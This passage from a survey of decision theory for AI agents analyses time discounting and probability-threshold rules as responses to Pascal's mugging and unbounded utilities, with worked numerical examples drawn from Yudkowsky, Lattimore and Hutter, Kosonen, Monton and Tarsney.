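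*Rationalists don’t care about the future* works through a more generous case, in which a civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy and expands at the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time, while the weight of utility halves every ten years. The post says that everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3% of total utility, but by its own formula that is the share of the first ten years. The conclusion still holds, since half of the total falls within 39 years and 99% within about 121. Expansion through space of any number of dimensions gives only polynomial growth, which an exponential discount eventually outweighs. The exceptions are cases of exponential growth in which the discounted sum may not be finite.

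According to the post, this neglect also has an advantage. An agent that cares enormously about the distant future might kill 90% of the people on Earth because they threaten a delicate transition, whereas a discounter would have no such motive. This makes discounting attractive as a limit on extreme payoffs, but it works by making the agent treat nearly everything after the next century or two as irrelevant.

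A cruder method than discounting is to cut off the agent's planning at a fixed time. Yudkowsky criticizes would-be builders of general AI who cut it off after a thousand years because they cannot make their mathematics work for an infinite future. Such an agent would be willing to make the galaxy explode, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. One commenter replied that a limited horizon works better than this, because people do not want to live in a galaxy that is going to explode in a year. An AI that aims to give people the world they want will therefore make sure in year 1,000 that no explosion is due in year 1,001.

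How much this protects later people depends on what the AI counts as giving people what they want. If it counts how satisfied they feel before the cut-off, hiding the coming explosion would work as well as preventing it. If it counts whether their wishes come true, it has to care about some events after year 1,000 despite the cut-off. Later generations then get as much protection as the people of year 1,000 want for them, and none if nobody is alive that year.

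### Preference reversals

Someone who dislikes these consequences might choose a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. Yudkowsky objects that any non-exponential curve puts an agent in conflict with its future selves. The hyperbolic curve, which psychologists often use to describe human choices, gives a payoff k years away a weight of 1/(1 + k), or more generally 1/(1 + κk), where a larger κ means less patience.

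Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 is due to receive option B, worth 100 in 2010, and can pay 1 each time it switches between B and option A, worth 140 in 2011. In 2008, B is two years away and worth 100/3 ≈ 33.3, while A is three years away and worth 140/4 = 35, so the agent pays to switch to A. In 2009, B is worth 100/2 = 50 and A only 140/3 ≈ 46.7, so it pays to switch back. It has now paid twice and is still due to receive B. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 prefers A in both years, because one further year of delay always reduces an option's value by 5%.

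People reverse their preferences in much the same way. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites the finding that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky that goals that are inconsistent over time are just different goals, and that they don't force an agent to fight its future selves any more than different preferences force two people to fight. The selves could bargain, or one could make a commitment that a third party enforces. Dai also thought the agent in the example would not pay twice. The 2009 self moves last and will choose B whatever happens. The 2008 self can foresee this by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first, so it can keep its money instead of wasting it on a payment.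 Dai added that a less orthodox decision theory might give the 2008 self some bargaining power, but still saw no reason to expect both selves to pay.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) develops the same idea formally, with one player for each time step. In its example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or accept 1 and let its next self choose between a reward of 3 at the second step and rewards of 1 and then 3 at the second and third. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values the three plans at 8, 5 and 9 and prefers the last. But the second self gives the remaining steps weights of 3 and 1, so it values the two continuations at 9 and 6. It would take the 3 at once, leaving the first self with the plan it values at 5. Knowing this, the first self takes the 4.

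Such a game has at least one equilibrium, a policy that no single self gains by departing from, if the value of the distant future shrinks to zero. But there may be several equilibria with different payoffs, and the theory has no rule for how the selves should agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. Dai's reply removes the double payment but leaves the agent with a coordination problem that an exponential discounter never has.

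An agent that does not know it is time-inconsistent can do much worse. Lattimore and Hutter describe one in a situation like Wyeth and Hutter's button example, where the reward grows the longer the agent waits. The agent values reward at the current step and the next step equally and ignores all later reward, so it always prefers to wait one more step and never collects anything.

### Which weightings keep plans stable

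A weighting is time-consistent if the agent never revises a plan merely because time has passed. An agent may use one list of weights at time 1 and a different list at time k. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for all dates from k onwards, the later weights equal the first weights multiplied by some positive constant. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change any choice, so at time k the agent ranks the remaining plans exactly as it did at time 1.

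The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent whose weights depend only on delay must discount exponentially to be consistent. If the weights for delays of zero, one and two days are w₀, w₁ and w₂, then today the agent compares tomorrow with the day after at a ratio of w₁ to w₂. Tomorrow it will compare the same two days at a ratio of w₀ to w₁. The two ratios agree only if w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀. By the same argument for later days, each weight must be the previous day's weight multiplied by the same number, γ.

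If the weights are tied to fixed dates instead of delays, almost any curve is consistent. One example is power discounting, which gives a reward at age t the weight t^(−β) for some β above 1. These weights have a finite sum, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. A cut-off at a fixed date is also consistent, so the agent willing to blow up the galaxy in year 1,001 would never change its mind. If the horizon always lies a thousand years ahead, the agent starts to care about that explosion in its second year, perhaps too late to prevent it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that an agent with a moving curve who could rewrite itself would want to fix the curve to the date of the rewriting. It would then be consistent from that date on, with the preferences it had when it rewrote itself.

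Small departures from time consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss by the total difference between successive lists of weights, so rounding errors in an exponential discount cannot cause an agent much loss. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations of agents with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounts in a simple environment, which reproduced several of the theoretical results.

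In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender disputes the usual argument that consistent discounting is a requirement of reason. That argument says an inconsistent discounter is open to exploitation, and he finds it deeply flawed. He holds that non-exponential discounting is often rational and that time should be treated more like distance in space, for which nobody expects a single constant rate. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021) agrees that if discounting is permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is too, but it argues for zero discounting as the standard.

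### Why a hyperbolic curve gives no bound

Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, which is a worse fault than inconsistency when the aim is to limit extreme payoffs. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the sum grows without limit. One unit of utility a year forever and two units a year forever therefore both have infinite value again. Lattimore and Hutter note that raising the weights to a power β just above 1 gives a similar curve with a finite sum. With β = 1.1, the sum is about 10.6.

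The sum grows slowly, but a mugger can still exploit it by promising a long enough life. If Bostrom's Pascal discounted hyperbolically by the year, the 10¹⁸ happy days he was promised, lived one after another, would be worth only about 13,000 happy days to him now, so he would keep his wallet. But the mugger could just as easily promise a life whose length in years is 10 to the power of 12 trillion. That would be worth more than 10¹⁶ happy days to Pascal, enough to offset the 1 in 10¹⁶ chance he gives the mugger of keeping the promise. An exponential discount of 5% a year would hold the value of any such life below 7,300 happy days. The forum post *Hyperbolic Discounting and Pascal’s Mugging* similarly argues that people who discount hyperbolically are easier to mug because they overvalue very distant rewards as well as immediate ones.

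The same post mentions a case where a hyperbolic curve is the correct response to risk. Suppose the agent faces a constant hazard but does not know its rate. If it gives a hazard rate of λ a year a probability proportional to e^(−λ), its chance of surviving t years is the average of e^(−λt) over all rates, which is exactly 1/(1 + t). Every year it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, so it becomes more patient as it ages. Once it has reached year s, its chance of reaching year t is (1 + s)/(1 + t), a constant multiple of the original weight, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition and its plans stay consistent. However, its expected lifespan is infinite because very low hazards remain possible.

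### The ethics of pure time preference

An exponential pure time preference avoids reversals and gives a finite sum, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should want an agent to have one. Yudkowsky finds it absurd that clean water for a poor family in 2008 should be 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and compares this to racial discrimination. A commenter replied that people reveal this preference when they borrow at 5%. But interest leads people with no time preference to make the same trades, so market behaviour cannot show what people ultimately value.

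The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey gave the best-known condemnation of pure time preference in 1928. In the formula economists draw from his work, the discount rate on consumption is r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and g is the growth rate of consumption. Ramsey held that δ should ideally be zero and called a positive δ "ethically indefensible". Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he also described applying his perspective "not merely to space but also to time", and wrote that the cooling of the world had almost no present value for him.

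Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argues that "A mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". Time is only roughly correlated with things that do matter, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of later generations, so policymakers should weigh those things directly. A genetic deformity in twenty years is no less bad than one next year. Compensation for the later one may cost less now, since money set aside today will grow, but that is irrelevant if nobody will pay the compensation.

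Parfit also considers the argument closest to using discounting against extreme payoffs. Without a discount, people alive today could be required to make any sacrifice for a small benefit that continued indefinitely. He replies that if we object to excessive sacrifice, we should limit the sacrifice. With a discount, we would also have to prevent a minor catastrophe soon instead of a major one later, even if preventing the major one took no extra sacrifice.

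Pure time preference also disadvantages people who are already alive, as *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) observes. If a child is born 25 years after a parent and each receives the same benefit at age 60, a 3% rate makes the child's benefit count less than half as much as the parent's.

Beard and Kaczmarek defend caring less about wellbeing the further in the future it lies, without claiming that later wellbeing is worth less in itself. They compare this to a parent's special concern for a child, which does not imply that other children matter less. Their reasons are that people can affect only the future, that relationships weaken with time, and that later generations will probably be richer and better able to bear the cost of helping others. They add that a preference for the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing the risk of human extinction. Because their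 argument depends on causes acting only forward in time, it does not support the enormous weights on the past that tempt Shulman's agent.

Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that the present generation as a whole may care more about the next one because it consists of their children, while later generations are more distant relatives. Parfit had accepted part of this argument, but he thought that such a discount should not apply to severe harms and should level off, since it is hard to see why the fifth generation should concern us more than the sixth. A weight that levels off above zero cannot make an endless sum converge, and exempting severe harms would leave the agent open to a mugger who threatens such harms.

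Others defend a positive rate on grounds of probability. The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argued in 1992 that it is wrong to discount for time rather than probability. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, calls this a false choice, because an analyst can use a small discount rate to represent the chance that outside events, such as extinction, will make a policy irrelevant. He also argues that a rate of zero would make everyone alive a slave to the future. The climate economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction. At that rate, a loss takes about 230,000 years, not 4,490, to shrink by a factor of a googol. This gives far more weight to the interests of future people, but it doesn't guarantee a bound for an agent that is unsure of the true risk.

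In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends roughly the position that the discounting remedy requires. On this view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, mere closeness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save people. He acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the view out of hand, but he finds it intuitively plausible. Even if he is right, the duty would have to weaken quickly enough with time for the discount weights to have a finite sum.

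## Ignoring improbable outcomes: the rules and the case for them

Time discounting barely reduces the value of an enormous payoff due tomorrow, however unlikely it is. With a probability threshold, the agent instead chooses a small number t, ignores every outcome with a probability below t, and maximises expected utility over the rest.

An agent can ignore an outcome without believing it impossible. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* gives the example of a cook who lacks an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook thinks about the effort and whether the shops are open, but not about causing a fatal crash on a short, familiar road. The cook knows a crash could happen but finds it too unlikely to factor in. Risk managers call such a risk *de minimis*, after the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

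The distinction matters for learning because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Even the victim in Yudkowsky's story, who started from one in a googolplex, could not believe the mugger after the sky tore open. An agent with a threshold keeps its own estimate and updates it as usual, so it would start to count the mugger's story if strong enough evidence raised the story's probability above t.

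### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St. Petersburg problem, also proposed solving it by ignoring very improbable cases. He wrote that they "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. Petra Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports the thresholds that later writers suggested. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. (Over a year it adds up to about 3.6%.) The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought would worry nobody.

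Nicholas Smith is one of two philosophers who have revived the idea of ignoring improbable outcomes. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), he holds that a rational agent may, but need not, ignore outcomes below some positive probability. He names no universal threshold, since it may differ between agents and between decisions. He also allows that the permission may not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. One of his targets is the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate so that the expected value depends on the order in which one adds them.

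Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) turns the permission into a requirement that agents discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵) and treats a run of 50 tails from a fair coin as negligible. He thinks each person may choose a threshold, within reason.

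Each prize in the St. Petersburg game adds $1 to the expected value, so a probability threshold sets the fair price by limiting how many prizes count. The game is worth about $13 under Buffon's threshold, $17 under Condorcet's and $50 under Monton's. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives $99 for a threshold of 1 in 10³⁰. Monton's threshold would also let Pascal, in Bostrom's version of the mugging, ignore the mugger's promise, which he gave one chance in 10¹⁶.

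The same reasoning applies to any list of outcomes. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/t outcomes can have a probability of t or more. A sum of finitely many finite terms converges, even if utility is unbounded and de Blanc's theorems cover the prior. But the threshold limits only the number of terms, not their size. With Buffon's figure, an offer with a one in 9,000 chance of being genuine can still outweigh everything else.

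### What exactly to leave out

"Ignore small probabilities" can mean several things, and a simple lottery shows how they differ. A player draws one ball from an urn of 100. The 50 white balls pay nothing, the 45 blue balls pay $10 each, the two green and two yellow balls pay $100 each, and the single red ball pays $10,000. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility, and the probability threshold is 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Without a threshold, a draw is worth $108.50, of which the red ball contributes $100.

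Dropping improbable outcomes is the simplest rule. Kosonen calls it naive discounting, and Martin Smith writes the value of an action A as

Σ Pr(O | A, and no outcome with a probability below t occurs) × u(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O and u(O) is the utility of O. In practice, the agent deletes the outcomes below t and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. In the urn, only the $10,000 prize goes, and the ticket is worth (0.45 × 10 + 0.04 × 100)/0.99, or about $8.59.

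The answer depends on what counts as one outcome. Every outcome is improbable if it is described in enough detail, down to the scratches on the ball. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them, which is why the green and yellow balls count together above. Even then, the rule fails for some gambles. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery that picks a whole number from −1 to N at random and pays that many dollars. If N is large enough, the probability of each prize falls below the threshold, so the agent ignores them all, though the game is clearly worth playing. The agent could instead ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but Pruss points out that this does not determine which outcomes to ignore first.

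Under a second rule, the agent ignores improbable states of the world. A state is a set of circumstances that determines what every option pays. Suppose another ticket on sale pays $1 if the ball is green and nothing otherwise. Green and yellow are then separate states with a probability of 2% each, so the agent ignores both along with red. The first ticket is now worth (0.45 × 10)/0.95, or about $4.74. If the shop withdrew the other ticket, green and yellow would merge into one state of 4%, and the first ticket's value would return to $8.59. Kosonen distinguishes versions of this rule by whether the agent compares its options in pairs, all together, or one at a time with the status quo.

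Tail discounting answers Pruss's question by ignoring the most extreme outcomes first. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, cuts a probability of t from each end, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the urn, the top 3% consists of the red ball and two of the $100 balls, and the bottom 3% consists of three white balls. Removing them leaves 94 balls worth $650 in total, an average of about $6.91. Pruss's lottery also keeps a sensible value, because trimming both ends equally leaves its average at (N − 1)/2 dollars.

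Stochastic discounting, as Kosonen calls it, keeps the probability of an extreme prize but caps its value. The agent multiplies the lowest prize by the chance of winning at least that much, then adds each further increase multiplied by the chance of reaching it, stopping when that chance falls below t. Here the first $10 has a 50% chance and the next $90 a 5% chance, which gives $5 + $4.50 = $9.50. The remaining $9,900 adds nothing because its 1% chance is below t, so the agent values the gamble as if the red ball paid $100.

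| Rule | What the agent leaves out | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nothing | $108.50 |
| Drop improbable outcomes | The $10,000 prize | $8.59 |
| Drop improbable states | The green, yellow and red balls | $4.74 |
| Cut both tails | The best 3% and the worst 3% | $6.91 |
| Cap improbable gains | Winnings above $100 | $9.50 |

If the red ball paid 3↑↑↑↑3 dollars, the expected value would explode and the other four values would stay exactly as they are.

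Under rules based on extremes, the agent's choice can also depend on whether it considers its total wealth or only changes to it. In one of Kosonen's examples, an agent with $2,000 can take $1 for certain, or a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise a gain of $10. The threshold is 2%. If the agent counts gains and losses from the status quo, it ignores the possible loss and takes the gamble. If it counts final wealth, it is certain to end up with at least $1,000, so no loss is extreme enough to ignore, and it takes the dollar.

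The same choice affects Pascal's mugging. Suppose Pascal already believes that he has a fair chance of going to heaven. A thousand quadrillion happy days is then not an extreme outcome for him, so he has to count the mugger's offer under a rule based on final outcomes. He can still refuse under a rule based on changes, because the mugger is very unlikely to add that much.

Most of Kosonen's versions use the neglected possibilities to break ties, so the agent prefers a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize to no ticket. She concludes that every version she examines still has serious problems.

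### The intuition against paying

The most direct argument for a probability threshold starts from the judgement that it is rational to refuse a mugger, however much is at stake. Martin Smith describes a stranger who demands a wallet and threatens a nuclear strike that would kill billions. If the chance that the threat is real is one in a billion, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation. A lower probability would reduce the expected harm, but counting the animals, the survivors' suffering and the people who would never be born would raise it again. If refusing is reasonable no matter how bad the threatened outcome is, then the decision cannot depend on how bad it is, and the agent must be entitled to ignore that outcome.

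Kosonen illustrates the case with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a biased coin. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which Satan returns with the same offer, up to 20 million times. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, but heads would bring a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts, as does every other civilisation Satan visits, because they all maximise expected utility. As a result, the universe is almost certain to contain nothing but misery.

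Smith adds an argument that does not depend on extreme payoffs. Many people would refuse to sacrifice one innocent life to prevent any number of mild headaches, but they would drive to a pharmacy to cure a single headache, despite the tiny risk of killing someone on the way. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can capture the first preference only by making a death infinitely bad, and then driving to the pharmacy for a headache is never justified. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can have both preferences.

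These cases give reason to doubt expected utility theory, but they don't show that a probability threshold is the right fix. Bounding the utility function also lets an agent refuse the mugger, and some philosophers would rather reject the intuition about these cases than the theory.

### Finite precision

Nicholas Smith argues that no practical norm can demand infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a plank one metre long, for example, succeeds if the length is within some tolerance. Smith holds that a norm requiring agents to consider every outcome, however improbable, would demand infinite precision. He concludes that there must be some positive probability below which an agent can ignore outcomes and still count as fully rational.

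This supports having a threshold but not any particular number, and it leaves open what sets the tolerance. The argument blocks the mugging only if the tolerance does not depend on the payoff. Carpenters work to tighter tolerances when more depends on the fit, and if an agent's tolerance likewise shrank as the stakes rose, the mugger could shrink it at will by raising the offer.

Rethink Priorities argues instead from the limited precision of beliefs. The chance that a fair coin first lands heads on the 100th flip is exactly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which follows from the description of the game. But the probability that a mugger is honest expresses uncertainty about what the world is like, and nobody has a model in which one mugger in a quadrillion keeps his word. The evidence may be too coarse for an agent to tell one chance in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁰. When the payoff is huge, this difference has a large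 effect on expected utility. The agent therefore has no usable probability to multiply by the payoff, and may round down to zero.

This account makes the threshold less arbitrary by placing it where the agent's evidence stops distinguishing between probabilities. But it gives no reason to ignore a known chance, so it doesn't help with the St. Petersburg game. Its defenders also have to explain why the agent should treat an imprecise probability as zero and not as some other number in the range the evidence allows.

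Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, applies a related idea to AI agents. A hardware fault, corrupted software or a spoofed sensor could make any physical agent's reasoning unreliable. Razdan suggests that the probability of such a failure is 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system, and proposes that the agent disregard every hypothesis less probable than such a failure. Razdan argues that a malfunction always explains the evidence for such a hypothesis better than the hypothesis does. A group of independent agents could use a lower threshold, since most of them are unlikely to fail at once.

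Razdan's step about evidence is too strong. A recorded sequence of 40 coin flips is believable despite a prior of about 10⁻¹², because a malfunction could just as easily have produced any of a trillion other records. The argument works against a hypothesis only if a malfunction would make the evidence about as likely as the hypothesis would. That may be true of a torn sky but not of improbable things in general.

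### Too few repetitions

A common argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. If an agent repeats a gamble many times, its average winnings will very likely be close to the expected value. Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) observes that a life may be too short for enough repetitions. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the chance that the offer is genuine is 10⁻²¹. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the probability that none of them was genuine would be 0.999999999998.

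Sotala assumes that expected utility guides single choices only because a policy of following it tends to produce the average payoff. He also assumes that the policy cannot produce that average when an event is too rare to happen even once. His first attempt at a rule is therefore to multiply an event's probability by the number of such deals one could make in a lifetime, and to ignore the probability if the result is less than one.

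He illustrates the rule with a lifetime of 1,000 units of time and three possible actions. Action A takes one unit, has an expected utility of 2 and succeeds a third of the time. Action B takes three units and succeeds once in 10¹⁴ attempts, but its expected utility is 10 to the power of Graham's number, which is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3. Action C takes five units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Over the lifetime, always choosing A gives an expected utility of 2,000, while always choosing C gives 4,000, with about two successes. Always choosing B would give only about 3 × 10⁻¹² expected successes, so the rule ignores B's payoff and C is the best policy.

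Sotala admits that the cut-off of one expected occurrence is probably too high, since it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts, and he has no principled way to choose a lower one. One reader suggested choosing the threshold that gives the best median outcome over a lifetime. Small everyday risks would still count because they add up, but a policy of paying muggers would almost certainly never bring a reward. The threshold depends on how long the agent expects to live and on whether it is choosing for itself or for its whole species.

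Monton appeals to a similar thought when he writes that "one only lives once". Rethink Priorities compares a certain $990 with a gamble that has one chance in a thousand of winning $1 million and otherwise loses $10. The gamble is worth a cent more in expectation. Someone who could take it millions of times should do so, but taking it once will almost certainly mean losing $10.

The weak point in Sotala's argument is the premise that the case for expected utility depends on long-run results. Defenders of expected utility also derive it from axioms about preferences that apply even to a single choice. One such axiom is that replacing part of a gamble with something better always improves the gamble. But the long-run argument cannot be used against Sotala. As Kosonen notes, it supports whichever policy is most likely to turn out best, and in Satan's game that policy is to refuse.

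### Tarsney's route without a threshold

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) reaches similar verdicts without choosing a probability threshold. He replaces expected utility with a single rule, which is to reject stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level.

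On its own, this rule seems far too weak. An agent that rejects only dominated options could refuse even a coin flip that gains 3 units of value on heads and loses 1 on tails. The flip has an expected value of 1, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss.

Tarsney's key point is that an agent's choice usually provides only part of what it cares about. Someone choosing a pension fund cares about total wealth at retirement, which also depends on a house and other savings. Someone who cares about the total value in the world is even less certain of the rest. Let β(x) be the probability density of this background value, and assume that it is independent of the agent's choice. If an option pays v₁, v₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the density of the overall total is

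p₁β(x − v₁) + p₂β(x − v₂) + …

So each possible payoff shifts a copy of the background curve, and the agent compares the blended curves.

Suppose that the background value follows a two-sided exponential curve centred on zero, with an average distance of 10 from zero. Without the coin flip, the agent has a 93.2% chance of a total above −20, a 50% chance of one above 0 and a 6.8% chance of one above 20. With the flip, these chances rise to 93.8%, 54.1% and 7.6%. The chance of exceeding any other total also rises, so the flip now dominates doing nothing, and the agent has to accept it. Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty makes any option with a higher expected value dominant in this way. Under a normal curve, whose tails thin out very quickly, the flip would never dominate, however wide the curve.

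Gambles on tiny probabilities need far more background uncertainty. A prize with probability p, however large, can raise the chance of reaching any given level of total value by at most p. Paying c for it lowers that chance by about the probability that the background value lies within c above the level. Paying can therefore dominate refusing only if the background value has at most a probability p of falling in any interval of width c. This condition does not depend on the size of the prize, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer.

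Bostrom's Pascal would give up one happy day for a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶. If he cares only about his own life, and his uncertainty about it spans 30,000 days, some single day must have a probability of at least 1 in 30,000. That is much more than 1 in 10¹⁶, so he may keep his wallet. But dominance might require an agent that cares about everyone to hand over the wallet. Eight billion people live through 10¹⁶ days in about 3,400 years, and such an agent could easily be unsure of the total value in the universe by more than that. The probability below which an agent may ignore an outcome depends on how uncertain it is about everything else, and falls as that uncertainty grows.

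Tarsney acknowledges that it seems odd for distant and irrelevant facts to affect what an agent must do, but he defends the result. One advantage of his approach is that it compares the chances at each level of payoff instead of adding up an infinite series, so the St. Petersburg game causes no failure of convergence. Unlike a threshold such as Monton's, his rule permits an agent to ignore improbable outcomes but does not require it to. Refusing the mugger does not dominate paying him either, so an agent that follows this rule alone may still hand over the wallet.

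## Where rules for ignoring small probabilities break down

Most objections to a probability threshold concern cases near it, where a tiny change in probability determines whether an outcome counts fully or not at all.

### Long shots just above the threshold

Suppose the threshold for ignoring probabilities is 1 in 100,000 and the agent's utility is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the agent will give up any guaranteed good, however great, for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something sufficiently better. That seems hardly more sensible than making the same trade at 1 in 100,000.

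In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is about to wipe out humanity, and that the price of one pint would keep the brewery's vaccine plant running. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the money one chance in a million of making the difference, so the combined probability is one in a quadrillion. Since 10 quadrillion people may yet live on Earth, the money saves ten lives in expectation. Ignoring probabilities below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would not exclude this case, because its probability is twice the threshold.

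In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a rule for ignoring small probabilities would only narrowly protect Pascal. Evidence five times as likely if the mugger is honest as if he is lying, perhaps a good card trick, would raise the probability of the mugger's promise to the threshold at which Pascal must stop ignoring it. He would then have to count the promise's full value.

A lower threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose the busy beaver machines' lengths of 46 and 58 bits set their prior probabilities. The five-rule machine then has a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion and the six-rule machine about 1 in 290 quadrillion. Monton's threshold excludes the six-rule machine, but a threshold of 1 in 10¹⁸ would include it. The longest running time the agent must consider would then rise from 47 million steps to more than 2↑↑↑5. If payoffs grow with running time, the expected utility is finite under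 either threshold, but under the lower one it is far too large for ordinary concerns to matter.

One reply is to also shrink probabilities just above the threshold, but not to zero. Kosonen answers that a larger prize can make up for the reduction. A low enough ceiling on utility would prevent this, but then the agent would no longer need a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. Vagueness removes the sharp boundary, but an unlimited payoff still dominates whenever its probability is clearly high enough to count.

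### Dividing an outcome into negligible parts

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern imagines a friend who treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero. You offer him a game with a 20-sided die. He wins a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and loses a ruinous sum on a 20. He ignores the 20, sees a guaranteed profit and accepts. He is more likely than not to be ruined within 14 rolls. If his threshold were lower, you could exploit it the same way using a die with more sides.

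In a second version, two faces win a penny and the other eighteen lose. The winning faces pay the same amount, so together they form one outcome with a probability of 1 in 10. If each losing face counts as a separate outcome, the friend ignores all eighteen and accepts a 90% chance of ruin. Kosonen proposes merging outcomes that the agent values equally. This would combine identical losses, but not losses that are each a penny larger than the last.

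Beckstead and Thomas give a simpler case, in which someone receives extra happy life of a random length between zero and one year. Every exact length has probability zero, so an agent that ignores outcomes below a probability threshold has nothing left to evaluate, however low the threshold is. Tail discounting solves this problem. It also protects Gwern's friend in the second game, because trimming 5% from each end keeps most of the losing faces.

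Whether Pascal buys the pint can also depend on how he divides the outcomes. He objects that even if the pint stops the plague, humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause. For an expected-utility maximiser, this lowers the pint's value from ten lives to a tenth of a life, which is still about 2,000 days. An agent with Monton's threshold would ignore the full future, because its probability is now only one in 10¹⁷. The shorter futures have a combined probability above the threshold, but the agent would ignore them too if it divided them into three equally likely groups.

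### Small risks that add up

A risk that is negligible in one decision can become almost certain over many. If Gwern's friend plays the first game 100 times, ignoring the danger each time, he has a 99.4% chance of ruin. Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. The friend would then reject the series, as he would under Sotala's lifetime rule. The agent must still decide which choices to group, and the risks may fall on different people or depend on what other agents do.

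Kosonen describes someone who celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Suppose the crowd has 10,000 people and the falling bullet has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting any particular one. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each person can ignore the danger and enjoy a few seconds of excitement, so the shot is better for everyone individually. But it has a 50% chance of hitting somebody. To condemn the shot, a defender of thresholds must reject the principle that an option is better overall if its prospects are better for each person, as Kosonen does.

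Her other example is an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose 100,000 defence systems could fire at it, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them fire, they have a 99.3% chance of success. But if each operator ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance and wants to save the small cost of firing, nobody fires.

The operators could instead ask whether, as a group, they have a significant chance of stopping the asteroid. An operator should then fire if thousands of others face the same choice, but not if there is only one system, even though the operator's own chance of success is the same in both cases. Kosonen considers this dependence on distant people's choices a further drawback.

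### Choosing an option that is never better

Some versions of the rule lead an agent to choose an option that is worse than the alternative in one case and better in none. In an example from Kosonen, a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and the probability threshold is 3%. Option A pays $10 for numbers 1 to 50, $100 for number 51 and nothing otherwise. Option B is the same except that it also pays $100 for number 50.

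An agent that ignores improbable outcomes drops the $100 prize from both options and rescales the remaining probabilities. A then offers a $10 prize for 50 numbers out of 99, worth about $5.05, and B offers a $10 prize for 49 numbers out of 98, worth $5. The agent chooses A because B improves on A by replacing a $10 prize with a $100 prize, which the agent ignores. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would not change this choice, because the values are not tied.

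If the agent instead ignores improbable states, it leaves numbers 50 and 51 out of both options. The values are then equal and the tie-breaker favours B. This solution creates a different problem, which appears with a threshold of 2% and three options:

| Number | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
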